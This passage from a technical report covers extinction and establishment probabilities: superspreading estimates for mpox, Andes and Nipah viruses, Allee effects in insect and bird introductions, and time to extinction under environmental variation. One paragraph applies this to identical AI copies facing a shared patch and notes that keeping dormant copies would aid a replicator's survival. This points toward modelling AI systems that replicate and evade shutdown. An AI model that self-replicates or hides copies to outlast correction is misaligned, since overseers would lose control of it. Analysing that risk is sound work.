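A good estimate of k also helps in judging whether one large cluster is alarming. With the monkeypox values, there is a 95% chance that the largest of 100 chains will have fewer than 17 cases. Assuming Poisson reproduction would lower that limit to 10 and cause many false alarms. In Los Angeles, the largest of 64 mpox clusters in 2023 and 2024 contained 16 sequenced cases. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* found that an R as low as 0.45 could easily produce a cluster that size if k was about 0.36.

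### Lines that nobody saw

Missing cases can bias the estimate of R in either direction. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated surveillance in which each case had some chance of being noticed. When one was, investigators looked for others in the same chain. If they found few others, chains appeared smaller than they were and the estimate of R was too low. If they found nearly all of them, they had full records of the large chains but no record of many small ones, and the estimate was too high. Both estimates were fairly reliable when surveillance caught at least 80% of cases.

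Errors in estimating k mostly make it too high, because isolated cases are the easiest to miss and reproduction looks more even without them. An estimate well below one therefore probably reflects real unevenness, but a high estimate may only reflect poor surveillance. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees* reports that leaving out every case with no recorded onward infection raised estimates of k about tenfold, and that MERS, Ebola and influenza then no longer looked uneven.

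Merging separate chains causes a similar error. In the monkeypox data, 19 of the 125 clusters contained more than one person infected by an animal. Counting each cluster as a single chain raises the estimate of R from 0.30 to 0.40 and hides most of the unevenness. Knowing how many introductions a cluster contains matters much more than knowing which introduction each case came from.

### Studying only the outbreaks that succeeded

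Researchers mostly study outbreaks that take off, and these are not typical. When R is 2, the founders of lines that go on to establish leave an average of 2.4 successors if reproduction is Poisson, 3.5 if it is geometric and nearly 14 if k is 0.1. The early growth of a successful outbreak therefore overstates R, especially when reproduction is very uneven. The bias fades as the line grows, because later copies reproduce normally and soon outnumber the lucky early ones.

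*Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* found this effect in simulated epidemics in Italy, where estimates from small outbreaks tended to be too high. Mercer, Glass and Becker, in *Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak*, list other causes, such as miscounted imported cases and outbreaks that begin in groups with unusually high transmission.

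Estimates for Andes virus, a rodent-borne virus that can pass between people, differ enough to change the forecast. *Reproduction numbers of Andes virus vary according to social setting* (Amemiya and Nishiura, 2026) gives an overall R0 of 0.24, at which every introduction dies out. But *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* uses an R0 of 2.12 and a k of 0.316, at which an introduction by one infected person would die out 71% of the time.

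The higher figure comes from a single outbreak in Chubut Province, Argentina, in 2018. *Andes virus reaches Europe* describes that outbreak as the largest on record, with 34 confirmed cases, and says three superspreading events at crowded gatherings drove it. The figure may be right for that setting before anyone intervened, and it suits a deliberately pessimistic scenario. It is a poor predictor of how far the next infected traveller will spread the virus, since researchers had enough data to calculate it only because the outbreak had grown.

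One remedy is to ignore the event that drew attention and count what happened afterwards. After a measles outbreak at Disneyland in California, *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* left out the initial spread in the park and followed transmission from the people exposed there.

The opposite selection occurs when a dataset contains only chains that have ended. The share-of-cases method then always gives an R below one, even if the replicator's true R is higher. With few chains, the upper end of the uncertainty interval can still exceed one, so it matters as much as the estimate.

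### Observation that ends too soon

A case found yesterday has had no time to infect anyone. Counting it as a zero makes R look too low and reproduction look more uneven than it is. Dropping all unfinished clusters can also bias the estimates, since the large ones take longest to finish.

Endo and colleagues faced this problem with the COVID-19 figures for 27 February 2020, when 36 of the 43 countries in their analysis had ongoing outbreaks. For countries with no new case for a week, they calculated the chance of a cluster of exactly the recorded size, and for the rest, the chance of one at least that large.

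South Korea had 17 imported cases and at least 605 local ones, while Kuwait had 43 imported cases and no local ones. Assuming an R0 of 2.5, the estimate of k was 0.1 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.2), which implies that about 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. Differences in testing and quarantine could explain some of the difference between countries, though simulations suggested that underreporting was unlikely to have made the estimate of k too low.

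Data from later in an epidemic can also understate how much superspreading there was at the start. Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking dynamics of superspreading through contacts, exposures, and transmissions*, modelled diseases that leave lasting immunity and spread through fixed networks of contacts. In their model, infection reaches well-connected people early and then moves on to people with fewer contacts. The average number of contacts among infected people peaks in less than half the time the epidemic takes to peak.

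### Too few cases to pin down k

Large spreaders are rare when k is small, so a short record may contain none, or one that dominates the data. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* collected 45 estimates of k for COVID-19, which ranged from 0.009 to 4.998. The highest, from Israel, had a 95% interval from 0.003 to infinity, so the data hardly constrained k.

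R and k can also be hard to tell apart, because a low R with fairly even reproduction can produce much the same clusters as a higher R with very uneven reproduction. When Endo and colleagues estimated both together, the interval for R0 ran from 1.4 to 12, and its upper end came mainly from their starting assumptions. Okada and Nishiura fitted 42 clusters and got an R of 0.77 (0.57 to 1.05) and a k of 0.30 (0.10 to 1.43). If a replicator had an R of 2 and k was known only to lie between 0.10 and 1.43, its extinction chance could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.89. Carrying such a range through the calculation is better than relying on the single best value of k.

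### A worked case: Nipah virus

Nipah virus passes from fruit bats to people, often through contaminated date palm sap, and sometimes spreads from person to person. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* (Kim, Mogasale and colleagues, 2026) compiles records of 67 outbreaks with 323 cases. Forty outbreaks consisted of a single case, and in six more, several people probably caught the virus from a shared source. Only 21 involved spread between people.

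They counted how many people each case had infected and fitted a negative binomial distribution, letting R differ between outbreaks but using one k for all. The typical R was 0.43 (0.26 to 0.75) and k was 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06). At those values, about 91% of cases infect nobody. As a check, 157 of the 323 cases (0.49) caught the virus from another person, close to the fitted average of 0.47 across outbreaks.

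They then tested how much the choice of data affected the estimate of R. Using only the 21 outbreaks with spread between people raised R to 0.55. For Bangladesh alone, R was 0.35, but the national count included 137 cases for which they had found no outbreak report. Treating all of those as isolated infections lowered R to 0.24, a deliberately low bound, since some of the 137 may have infected others.

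It can be right to include a case that nobody identified. In Siliguri, India, in 2001, for example, an unknown first patient infected nine people. The original investigators had not counted this patient as a case, but Kim and colleagues did, because leaving out a known large spreader would make reproduction look more even than it was. Removing this patient and one other inferred case barely changed the results, because the data included so many other cases.

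The estimate of R stayed below one in all these tests, but the evidence is weaker for India alone, where it comes from only 13 outbreaks. Looser starting assumptions raised the Indian estimate from 0.47 to 0.84, with an interval from 0.30 to 3.04. Hospitals were the setting for 93% of person-to-person infections in India, compared with 7% in Bangladesh, so an R measured in one country may not apply in the other.

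With a k this small, a run of failed introductions would be weak evidence about whether a new strain was dangerous. A single introduction of a strain with an R of 2 and the same k of 0.04 would still die out 95% of the time. Ten introductions would all die out 61% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for a replicator with the same R whose offspring numbers followed a geometric distribution.

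## How many founders are needed when small groups do worse

The formula for several founders assumes that each one has the same chance of establishing a population whether it arrives alone or with a hundred others. This is wrong for many organisms, because individuals do worse when few others are around. Ecologists call this an *Allee effect*, after W. C. Allee, who described it in the 1930s.

Sexual reproduction is the most familiar reason small groups do worse. For example, females of the European strain of the spongy moth, a forest pest in North America, can't fly. They attract males by scent, and many never mate where moths are sparse. A small group can also be all one sex by chance. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, this happens half the time in a group of two, 6% of the time in a group of five and 0.2% in a group of ten. A founder that has already mated, like a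 hornet queen, avoids these problems, and so does any replicator that copies itself without a partner.

*Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations* (Dennis, Assas and colleagues, 2015) lists other reasons small groups do worse. When a group is small, animals that protect each other from predators lose more members, and predators that hunt together catch less. A dense population may also resist competitors that would displace a sparse one. These disadvantages matter only if they outweigh the benefits of being in a small group. An insect in a sparse population may struggle to find a mate but have plenty to eat, so its overall success may not fall.

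An Allee effect is *weak* if small populations still grow on average, but more slowly than medium-sized ones, and *strong* if populations below some threshold size shrink on average.

### A growth equation with a threshold

The mathematician Vito Volterra published the first growth equation with an Allee effect in 1938. He reasoned that births depend on meetings between the sexes, which are proportional to the square of the population size, while deaths are proportional to the size itself. Crowding then reduces births in large populations. The result can be written as

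growth rate = s × N × (1 − N/K) × (N/A − 1).

Here N is the current population, K is the size at which crowding stops growth, A is the threshold and s is the death rate per individual. When N is below A, the last factor is negative, so the population shrinks. This makes the factor more negative, and the population never recovers.

In an example from Dennis and colleagues, the threshold A is 20, the carrying capacity K is 80 and the rate constant s is 0.8. A population of 10 loses 3.5 individuals per unit of time, while one of 30 gains 7.5. Because the equation tracks only averages, it predicts that 19 founders will always fail and 21 will always succeed.

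The threshold rises with the death rate. If the death rate in this example rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and births stay the same, A doubles to 40 and K falls to 60. Above a death rate of 1.25 there is no threshold, and a population of any size dies out. A strong Allee effect makes eradication easier, because once a control programme pushes a population well below A, the remaining individuals will usually die out on their own.

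### How chance produces an S-shaped curve

With so few individuals, chance can move a group across the threshold in either direction. *Establishing a beachhead*, which models invading species spread over several linked populations, finds that groups starting below the threshold can still succeed.

To see how often, suppose that each copy disappears at a constant rate and that, when n copies are present, the copying rate divided by the removal rate is

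Rₙ = 2n ÷ (n + 10).

R is 0.18 for a lone copy, exactly 1 at the threshold of 10 copies, and close to 2 in very large groups. A formula in *Immigration-extinction dynamics of stochastic populations* (2013) gives a lone founder a (1/2)¹¹ chance of establishing, or about one in 2,000. For n founders, the chance equals that of getting at least 11 heads in n + 10 tosses of a fair coin. The table compares this replicator with one whose R is 2 at every group size.

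| Founders | Establishes, threshold of 10 | Establishes, no Allee effect | Logarithm of failure chance, threshold of 10 | Logarithm of failure chance, no Allee effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 50% | −0.0005 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 6% | 97% | −0.06 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 41% | 99.9% | −0.5 | −6.9 |
| 15 | 79% | over 99.9% | −1.6 | −10.4 |
| 20 | 95% | over 99.9% | −3.0 | −13.9 |
| 30 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | −6.8 | −20.8 |

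With the threshold, the chance of establishment follows an S-shaped curve as the number of founders increases. It stays close to zero for small groups, rises steeply around ten founders and then levels off. Without the threshold, the first founder raises the chance the most, and each additional founder raises it by less than the one before.

The reason is short enough to derive. Write uₙ for the chance that n copies establish. The next event either adds a copy or removes one, so uₙ is a weighted average of uₙ₊₁ and uₙ₋₁, with weights in the ratio Rₙ to 1. Rearranging gives

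uₙ₊₁ − uₙ = (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) ÷ Rₙ.

Each extra founder raises the chance of establishment by more than the one before it while Rₙ is below one, and by less once Rₙ is above one. The chance therefore rises most steeply where Rₙ equals one.

In *Allee effects in stochastic populations*, Dennis (2002) reached the same result for a much more general class of models, in which chance can affect individuals separately or change conditions for all of them. In each case the curve changes from steepening to flattening exactly at the threshold of the average-based model. Without an Allee effect, chance births and deaths do not produce this pattern, even though they endanger small populations.

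A weak Allee effect produces no S-shape in this model, because Rₙ is above one at every size, but it can still raise the chance of extinction. If R is 1.1 for a lone copy, 1.5 for two and 2 for larger groups, a single founder's line dies out 68% of the time instead of 50%. Dennis and colleagues likewise found that weak Allee effects matter once a model includes random fluctuations, mainly because the population spends longer at low numbers.

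Because of the S-shape, data on successful invasions alone would also give a poor idea of how many founders usually arrive. *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect* (2013) calculates that the founder groups behind successful invasions are larger than typical arriving groups, especially when most arriving groups are well below the threshold.

### Testing for an Allee effect

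For independent founders, the logarithm of the failure chance qⁿ is n × ln(q), so its graph against n is a straight line that slopes down from zero. With an Allee effect, the curve starts out flatter and gets steeper as founders begin to help each other. In the table, the first five founders lower the logarithm by only 0.06, while going from 15 to 20 lowers it by 1.4.

This test can detect even a weak Allee effect. In the weak example above, the first, second and third founders lower the logarithm by 0.39, 0.56 and 0.69, although the establishment curve has no S-shape.

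With real releases, it is often easier to work out the success chance per founder that each result implies. If a share F of releases with n founders fail, that chance is

p = 1 − F^(1/n).

It should be the same for every release size if founders are independent, and rise with release size if there is an Allee effect.

Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantifying invasion risk* that differences between sites bend the line the opposite way. Small releases fail at good and bad sites alike, while large ones fail mostly at bad sites, where extra founders make little difference. The line therefore flattens as n grows. If no group can establish at 30% of sites, the failure rate can't drop below 30%. A storm or a pesticide that wipes out whole groups regardless of their size has a similar effect.

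Some errors in the records can look like an Allee effect. A small release takes longer to grow into a noticeable population, so an inspector who checks too early may record it as a failure. People may also keep adding animals to a population that is already thriving, which makes successful introductions look as if they started with more founders than they did.

Many studies plot the probability of establishment against the logarithm of founder number. On that scale, the curve is S-shaped even if each founder succeeds or fails independently, so an S-shape is evidence of an Allee effect only if it appears when the plain number of founders is on the axis.

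These influences can also cancel out. In *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, Duncan (2016) warns that the simple models can detect an Allee effect only when sites don't vary much. A straight line is therefore consistent with founders being independent but doesn't prove it.

### Evidence from insect releases

People who use insects to control weeds and dung choose how many to release, so their records are unusually informative. Jane Memmott and colleagues released a sap-sucking insect called the broom psyllid at 55 sites, using six planned group sizes, and checked five years later where it had established. The data appendix to *Quantifying invasion risk* lists every outcome. The last column below is calculated with the formula for p.

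| Planned release | Average actual release | Established | Implied success chance per founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 of 10 | 11% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4 of 10 | 6% |
| 30 | 25.7 | 6 of 10 | 4% |
| 90 | 79.2 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| 270 | 205.2 | 5 of 5 | – |

Larger releases established more often, but the chance per founder fell as release size rose, which is the opposite of an Allee effect. One of the successful releases was a single insect. If every psyllid had an 11% chance of founding a population, a release of 79 would fail about once in 11,000 attempts, yet two of the ten releases of that size failed. Ten releases per size is too few to estimate the chance for any one size well, but the trend is the same across all sizes. The most likely explanation is that some sites were much better than others.

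Other insects have also established from one founder. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* reports that a single mated female of *Galerucella calmariensis*, a leaf beetle introduced to control the weed purple loosestrife, founded a field population that lasted at least five years.

The dung beetles that Australia imported between 1969 and 1984 show how much the site can matter. Duncan analysed 391 releases of two species:

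- *Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 releases, which ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles. The number released made almost no difference. Where the average temperature in the wettest quarter of the year was below 15°C, all 37 releases failed, and where it was above 25°C, all 172 succeeded.
- *Onitis alexis* established in 46 of 98 releases of between 60 and 2,000 beetles, and larger releases did better. The results fitted independent founders about as well as a model with extra variation between sites. On average, each beetle had only a 0.19% chance of founding a lasting line. At that rate, it would take about 365 beetles for an even chance of establishment and about 2,400 for a 99% chance.

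A need for hundreds of founders doesn't imply a threshold, since large numbers are also needed when each founder independently has a very poor chance of success. But these records can't rule out an Allee effect, because no release had fewer than 50 beetles and the effect would be strongest below that size.

*Insect population dynamics under Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers started populations of the fruit pest *Drosophila suzukii* with 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 pairs and followed their early growth for eight weeks. None went extinct, and the populations that began with a single pair grew fastest, at a weekly rate of 1.73, compared with 1.4 for those that began with 100 pairs. This is good evidence against an Allee effect under those conditions, but the researchers had supplied each founder with a mate, which a lone fly in the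 wild would have to find.

### Evidence from birds and from many species together

European settlers in New Zealand released many kinds of birds and kept records of the releases. Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996), in *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds*, compared 79 species across 496 introduction events and found that species released more often and in greater numbers were more likely to establish.

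Sceptics argue that large release totals may be a result of success rather than its cause, because settlers may have kept releasing species that were already doing well. Moulton and Cropper raised this objection in 2019 about a worldwide dataset of 832 bird introductions, in which they found no effect of founder number.

Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* and found a clear effect. They argue that Moulton and Cropper miscalculated their uncertainty intervals and based one test only on releases of 2 to 10 birds, a range too narrow to show much. They also cite earlier work in which founder number predicted success even for birds introduced in a single release, which answers the objection about cause and effect more directly.

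Releasing more birds does improve the odds of establishment, but only modestly. After Blackburn and colleagues allowed for differences between bird families and locations, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds by about 2.6. If founders were identical and independent, the odds would rise at least tenfold. The most likely reason for the gap is that many introductions went to unsuitable places, which Blackburn and colleagues consider a major cause of failure. The records therefore support releasing more birds, but they don't show a threshold number of founders.

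Experiments give a steeper relationship. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 11 experiments that reported the outcome of each introduction. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11 (95% interval 7.0 to 18.5), and adding founders mattered most between 10 and 100. Independent founders with a success chance of a few per cent each would also produce this pattern, so it need not indicate an Allee threshold. By comparison, in the worked example with a threshold of 10, going from 2 founders to 20 multiplies the odds by about 6,000. An average over different species could still hide a threshold in some of them.

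Kramer, Dennis and colleagues (2009), in *The Evidence for Allee Effects*, found conclusive evidence of Allee effects in 59 animal species, but for most populations they found no good evidence of a critical density below which numbers shrink. An analyst who assumes a strong Allee effect in a new replicator should therefore be able to name the mechanism behind it. If no such mechanism exists, the assumption could make a small introduction look much safer than it is.

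### One large introduction or many small ones

If each of N independent introductions has a chance P of establishing, they all fail with chance (1 − P)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^N.

Suppose someone splits M founders into N equal groups at separate sites. If each founder's line dies out independently, with the same chance q at every site, each group fails with chance q^(M/N). The chance that all N groups fail is then q^M, the same as for one large group.

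With an Allee effect, splitting founders into separate groups lowers the chance that any of them establish. With a threshold of 10, as in the earlier example, 20 founders in one group establish 95% of the time. At least one group establishes 65% of the time with two groups of ten, 22% with four groups of five, and 1% with twenty lone founders.

Differences between sites, by contrast, favor splitting the founders up, because a single release fails if its site is bad. The next table shows several ways to divide 60 founders. In the last two columns, each site independently has a 30% chance of being unable to support a population.

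| Releases | Threshold of 10, all sites good | Threshold of 10, some sites hopeless | No Allee effect, some sites hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 60 | over 99.9% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 of 30 | over 99.9% | 91% | 91% |
| 3 of 20 | over 99.9% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 of 10 | 96% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 12 of 5 | 52% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 60 of 1 | 3% | 2% | over 99.9% |

When both effects are present, three groups of 20 work best here. Each group is large enough to get past the threshold most of the time, and the three sites are unlikely to all be unsuitable. Without an Allee effect, splitting the founders into even more groups is better.

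The graph of the logarithm of the failure chance against n also shows whether one large group or several small ones would do better. One large group has the advantage if the line gets steeper as n increases, and several small groups do if it flattens, as long as their sites are independent. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* reports that models of insect releases consistently favour either a few large releases or many small ones, which makes sense if the answer depends on which effect is stronger.

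For anyone trying to keep a replicator out, the size of arriving groups can matter more than the total number of arrivals. With a threshold of 10 and good sites, a 95% chance of at least one establishing would require about 6,100 lone founders arriving separately, or six groups of ten. Without an Allee effect, and with R equal to 2, five lone founders would be enough.

### Repeated arrivals at the same place

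The formula for N introductions assumes independent groups, so it does not apply if later founders join survivors of earlier arrivals. Late arrivals can rescue a dwindling population or restart one that has died out. But founders that arrive all at once form a larger group from the start, which helps when there is an Allee effect.

Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested this with 842 laboratory populations of flour beetles. Each population received 20 beetles in total, either all at once or over two, four or five generations. The beetles lived mostly on corn flour, a poor food, and the researchers expected their numbers to grow by only about 20% per generation.

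After seven generations, about 98% of the populations that received four beetles five times were still alive, compared with about 80% of those that received all 20 at once. Later arrivals helped by restarting populations that had died out, which happened at least once in 104 of the 602 populations with more than one introduction.

However, much of the difference came from when the populations were counted. Those that received their last beetles in the fifth generation had had less time to die out. When Koontz and colleagues compared populations three generations after their last arrivals, the figure for five introductions of four beetles was 99%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for a single introduction of 20. Two introductions of ten had the lowest figure, 92%.

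The experiment doesn't settle what happens under a strong Allee effect, partly because the researchers assumed that the introduced females had already mated. Koontz and colleagues cite simulations by Drolet and Locke in which a few large introductions did better than many small ones when there was an Allee effect, and worse when there wasn't. They also describe an experiment with an invasive shrimp-like animal, *Hemimysis anomala*, in which one large introduction survived better than several small ones with the same total number of animals.

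Steady arrivals can also hold a population at a low level for a long time. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, the threshold is 30 without arrivals. With three arrivals per unit of time, the threshold drops to about 23 and the population settles at about five. On average it stays there indefinitely, but chance can carry it past 23, after which it grows rapidly.

Drake and Lodge (2006), in *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment*, suggest that this may explain why some invaders stay rare for years after discovery and then spread widely. Stopping the arrivals while the invader is still rare would return the threshold to 30, and a population of five would probably die out without further action.

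## Separating individual bad luck from bad conditions, and estimating time to extinction

Some of the psyllid releases probably failed because the individual insects were unlucky, and others because the site was poor. Conditions can also change over time at a single site. Ecologists call chance events that affect each copy separately *demographic stochasticity*, as when one hornet queen drowns and another doesn't. *Environmental stochasticity* means changes in conditions that help or harm all copies at once, such as a cold spring. The basic equation q = f(q) covers only demographic stochasticity.

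Individual luck averages out as numbers grow. If V₁ is the variance in how much each individual adds to growth, individual luck adds V₁ ÷ N to the variance in the growth rate of a population of N individuals. Changes in conditions add Vₑ, which is the same at any population size. Suppose V₁ is 1 and Vₑ is 0.1. Individual luck then contributes ten times as much variance as conditions when there is one copy, the same amount when there are ten, and a hundredth as much when there are 1,000. Melbourne's encyclopedia article *Demographic stochasticity* notes that individual luck often becomes negligible at around 100 individuals, though that figure varies by several orders of magnitude.

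### How long an established population lasts

If there is a limit on a population's size, it will almost always die out eventually, so the useful question is how long that takes. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, analysed a population that grows at an average rate r until it reaches a ceiling, K, and counts as extinct when it falls to one individual. If long-run growth is positive, the mean time to extinction under individual luck alone is roughly proportional to

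e^(aK) ÷ K, where a = 2r ÷ V₁.

Under changing conditions alone, it is roughly proportional to

K^c, where c = 2r ÷ Vₑ − 1.

The table applies Lande's full formulas to a population that starts at its ceiling, with r = 0.1 per year, V₁ = 1 and Vₑ = 0.1.

| Ceiling K | Mean years to extinction, individual luck only | Mean years to extinction, changing conditions only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 130 |
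| 20 | 140 | 320 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 210 million | 1,900 |
| 200 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3,900 |

Individual bad luck is a greater danger than changing conditions to the smallest populations here, but it hardly matters once the population ceiling reaches 100. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 200 multiplies the time to extinction by more than 200 million under individual luck, but only doubles it under changing conditions.

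A population with a long mean time to extinction can still die out soon. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) explain in *Stochastic models of population extinction* that an established population's time to extinction is exponentially distributed in almost any model, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/T), where T is the mean. A population with a mean of 1,900 years has a 5% chance of dying out in the next century.

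The mean is even less informative for a new introduction. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander show in *Extinction times for birth-death processes* that, under steady conditions, the mean time to extinction for n founders is approximately T × (1 − 1/R0ⁿ), where the second factor is Whittle's chance of a major outbreak. With one founder and an R0 of 2, the mean is T/2, but about half of such lines die out almost at once and the rest last for T on average. The chance of establishment and the time to extinction after establishment are better reported separately.

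### Where the two exponents come from

If only individual luck matters, each copy's line fails independently with probability q, so the chance that a population of K copies collapses is about q^K. When R is just above 1, −ln(q) is approximately 2(R − 1) ÷ v, which is the survival chance from the branching calculation and the same quantity as Lande's a. The chance of collapse is therefore about e^(−aK), and the waiting time for collapse rises roughly as e^(aK).

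Changing conditions multiply the whole population up or down, so it helps to follow the logarithm of its size. If numbers rise by 30% one year and fall by 30% the next, the average change is zero but 9% of the population has gone. Variation therefore lowers the long-run growth rate, which in Lande's model is

g = r − Vₑ ÷ 2.

To go extinct, the population has to fall from K to 1, a drop of ln(K) on the logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of population size drifts upward at rate g with variance Vₑ, the chance of it ever falling that far is e^(−2g ln(K) ÷ Vₑ). This equals K^(−c), where c = 2g ÷ Vₑ, so the time to extinction rises as K^c.

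The exponent is very sensitive to how variable conditions are, as the next table shows for r = 0.1.

| Vₑ | Long-run growth rate g | c | Mean years, K = 100 | Mean years, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 3 | 4.4 million | 36 million |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.33 | 250 | 370 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 140 |
| 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.33 | 45 | 56 |

Under environmental variation, the time to extinction rises faster than proportionally with K when r exceeds Vₑ, and a population of modest size can last a very long time. An analysis by Goodman, earlier than Lande's, concluded that the time always rises less than proportionally, so only enormous populations would last. Lande traced this conclusion to an assumption that r is below Vₑ ÷ 2, which makes long-run growth negative, and remarked that few species would exist if that were generally true.

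If long-run growth is negative, a large size adds little to a population's survival time under either kind of chance, because the time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of K. *Stochastic population models* (Engen 2011) gives an example without randomness, in which a population of 1,000 declines by 1% a year and lasts 687 years. Doubling the starting number would add only 69 years.

### Catastrophes

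Lande modelled catastrophes as sudden events that arrive at random, λ per year on average, and remove a fixed proportion of the population. If each one lowers the logarithm of population size by ε, the long-run growth rate is r − λε. When that is positive, the mean time to extinction rises as

K^(β/ε), where β is the positive solution of β ÷ (e^β − 1) = λε ÷ r.

Suppose each catastrophe leaves 13.5% of the population alive, so that ε is 2, and the population grows at 0.1 a year between catastrophes. With one catastrophe per century on average, the exponent is 1.33 and doubling the ceiling multiplies the time to extinction by 2.5. With one every 50 years, the exponent falls to 0.81 and the multiplier to 1.75. If catastrophes come more often than every 20 years, long-run growth is negative and raising the ceiling barely lengthens the time to extinction.

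Lande found that individual luck matters least in sufficiently large populations, but that either environmental variation or catastrophes can be the greater danger, depending on their size and frequency. This only partly supports the ranking conservation biologists had often used, which put catastrophes first, environmental variation second and individual luck last. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) object that general results of this kind treat catastrophes simply, usually as extreme swings in birth and death rates or as random events that remove a large share of the population.

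### When R changes from one generation to the next

Variation lowers long-run growth in branching processes too. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, studied lines in which all copies in a generation face the same conditions, which change at random between generations. They proved that extinction is certain if the average of ln(R) is zero or less. If it is above zero, the line can survive, provided that generations in which almost every copy fails are rare enough. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, also studied the extinction probabilities of such processes.

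Suppose R is 3 or 0.3 with equal chance in each generation. Its mean is 1.65, which would allow survival if conditions were constant. But the average of ln(R) is (1.099 − 1.204) ÷ 2, or −0.053, so extinction is certain. A good generation and a bad one together multiply the population by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the geometric mean of R is √0.9, or about 0.95.

The expected number of copies still grows by 65% per generation, so a single founder leads to an expected 150 copies after ten generations. If five of those generations are good and five are bad, however, the expected number is only 0.59. More than a third of the 150 comes from the one history in 1,024 in which all ten generations are good and the expected number is 59,049.

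Dyakonova, Vatutin and Sagitov (2011), in *Survival of branching processes in random environments*, give a short proof that such a line must die out:

- To be alive now, a line must have been alive in every earlier generation.
- The chance that it was alive in any particular generation can't exceed the expected number of copies at that point, given the conditions up to then.
- That expected number is the product of all the R values so far. Its logarithm is a random walk, with steps of +1.10 and −1.20 in this example, and a walk with a downward trend eventually falls below any level.

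Once the product has dropped to one in a million, a single founder's line has at most a one-in-a-million chance of still being alive, however good later conditions are.

Starting with more founders only delays extinction. For 1,000 founders, the walk has to fall a further 6.9, which takes about 130 generations on average. The delay can be much longer, since 31% of possible 100-generation histories contain the 53 or more good generations needed for net growth.

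The outcome depends on all the copies having good and bad generations together. If each copy instead independently had an average of either 3 or 0.3 successors, with Poisson variation around that average, R would still be 1.65. But a single founder's line would die out only 59% of the time, and ten founders' lines would all die out about 0.5% of the time. Identical AI copies are closer to the case of shared good and bad generations when one patch can hit all of them. A replicator that kept some copies dormant through bad generations could raise its geometric mean.

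### More founders help less when they share conditions

Even when long-run growth is positive, the formula qⁿ fails if founders share changing conditions. *The asymptotic behaviour of extinction probability in the Smith–Wilkinson branching process* (2016) shows that, for large numbers of founders, the extinction chance still falls roughly geometrically with each added founder if R is above one in every possible environment. If R is sometimes below one, the extinction chance falls more slowly, as a power of the number of founders, n^(−θ).

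With R equally likely to be 3 or 0.5, the geometric mean is 1.22, so survival is possible. The exponent θ, the positive number for which R^(−θ) averages one, is 0.52 here. Once there are many founders, a tenfold increase in their number therefore divides the extinction risk by only about 3.3. The exponent arises for the same reason as Lande's c, because a run of bad generations has to shrink the group by a factor of about n, and the chance of such a run falls as a power of n.

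Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, showed the problem with qⁿ by simulating populations whose average number of offspring switched between 0.76 and 1.16. The theoretical extinction chance for one founder matched the simulations. Raising it to the hundredth power gave the wrong answer for 100 founders, because the same switches affected all of their lines.

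They also found that the geometric mean doesn't determine a population's chance of being alive at a given date. They compared three replicators with a geometric mean of 0.775, each starting with 100 individuals. One switched randomly between averages of 0.8 and 0.75, another between 0.6 and 1.0, and the third between 0.5 and 1.2. All were certain to die out, but after 15 generations the third, which varied most, had the largest share of populations still alive. When the long-run trend is downward, variable conditions give a few populations enough good generations to last longer. An estimate for a fixed period, such as the next 20 generations, therefore needs a simulation as well as the geometric mean.

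Dyakonova and colleagues warn that averages over many possible histories can mislead in biology, because a real population has only one history. If the chance of survival is 50% on average, it might be 90% in a run of good generations and 10% in a run of bad ones.

### Telling the two kinds apart in data

The most precise method is to follow individuals over several periods and count how many successors each one leaves. The variation among individuals within a period measures individual luck, and changes in the average from one period to the next measure changing conditions. Some of the change in the average is still individual luck, because an average over a few individuals fluctuates even when conditions are constant.

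*Harvest and decimation affect genetic drift and the effective population size*, a study of wild reindeer, handles this by subtraction. The variance of yearly changes in the logarithm of population size (weighted for age and sex) is approximately

Vₑ + V₁ ÷ N.

If a population of 50 had a total variance of 0.05, and observations of individuals gave a V₁ of 1, individual luck would account for 0.02 and changing conditions for the remaining 0.03.

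Analysts who have only population counts can fit a model with a separate probability distribution for each kind of chance. Melbourne says this typically takes twenty or more time points. Crowding and counting errors also make the numbers fluctuate, so an analyst who ignores them may attribute too much of the fluctuation to the environment. The model also needs to include lasting differences between individuals.

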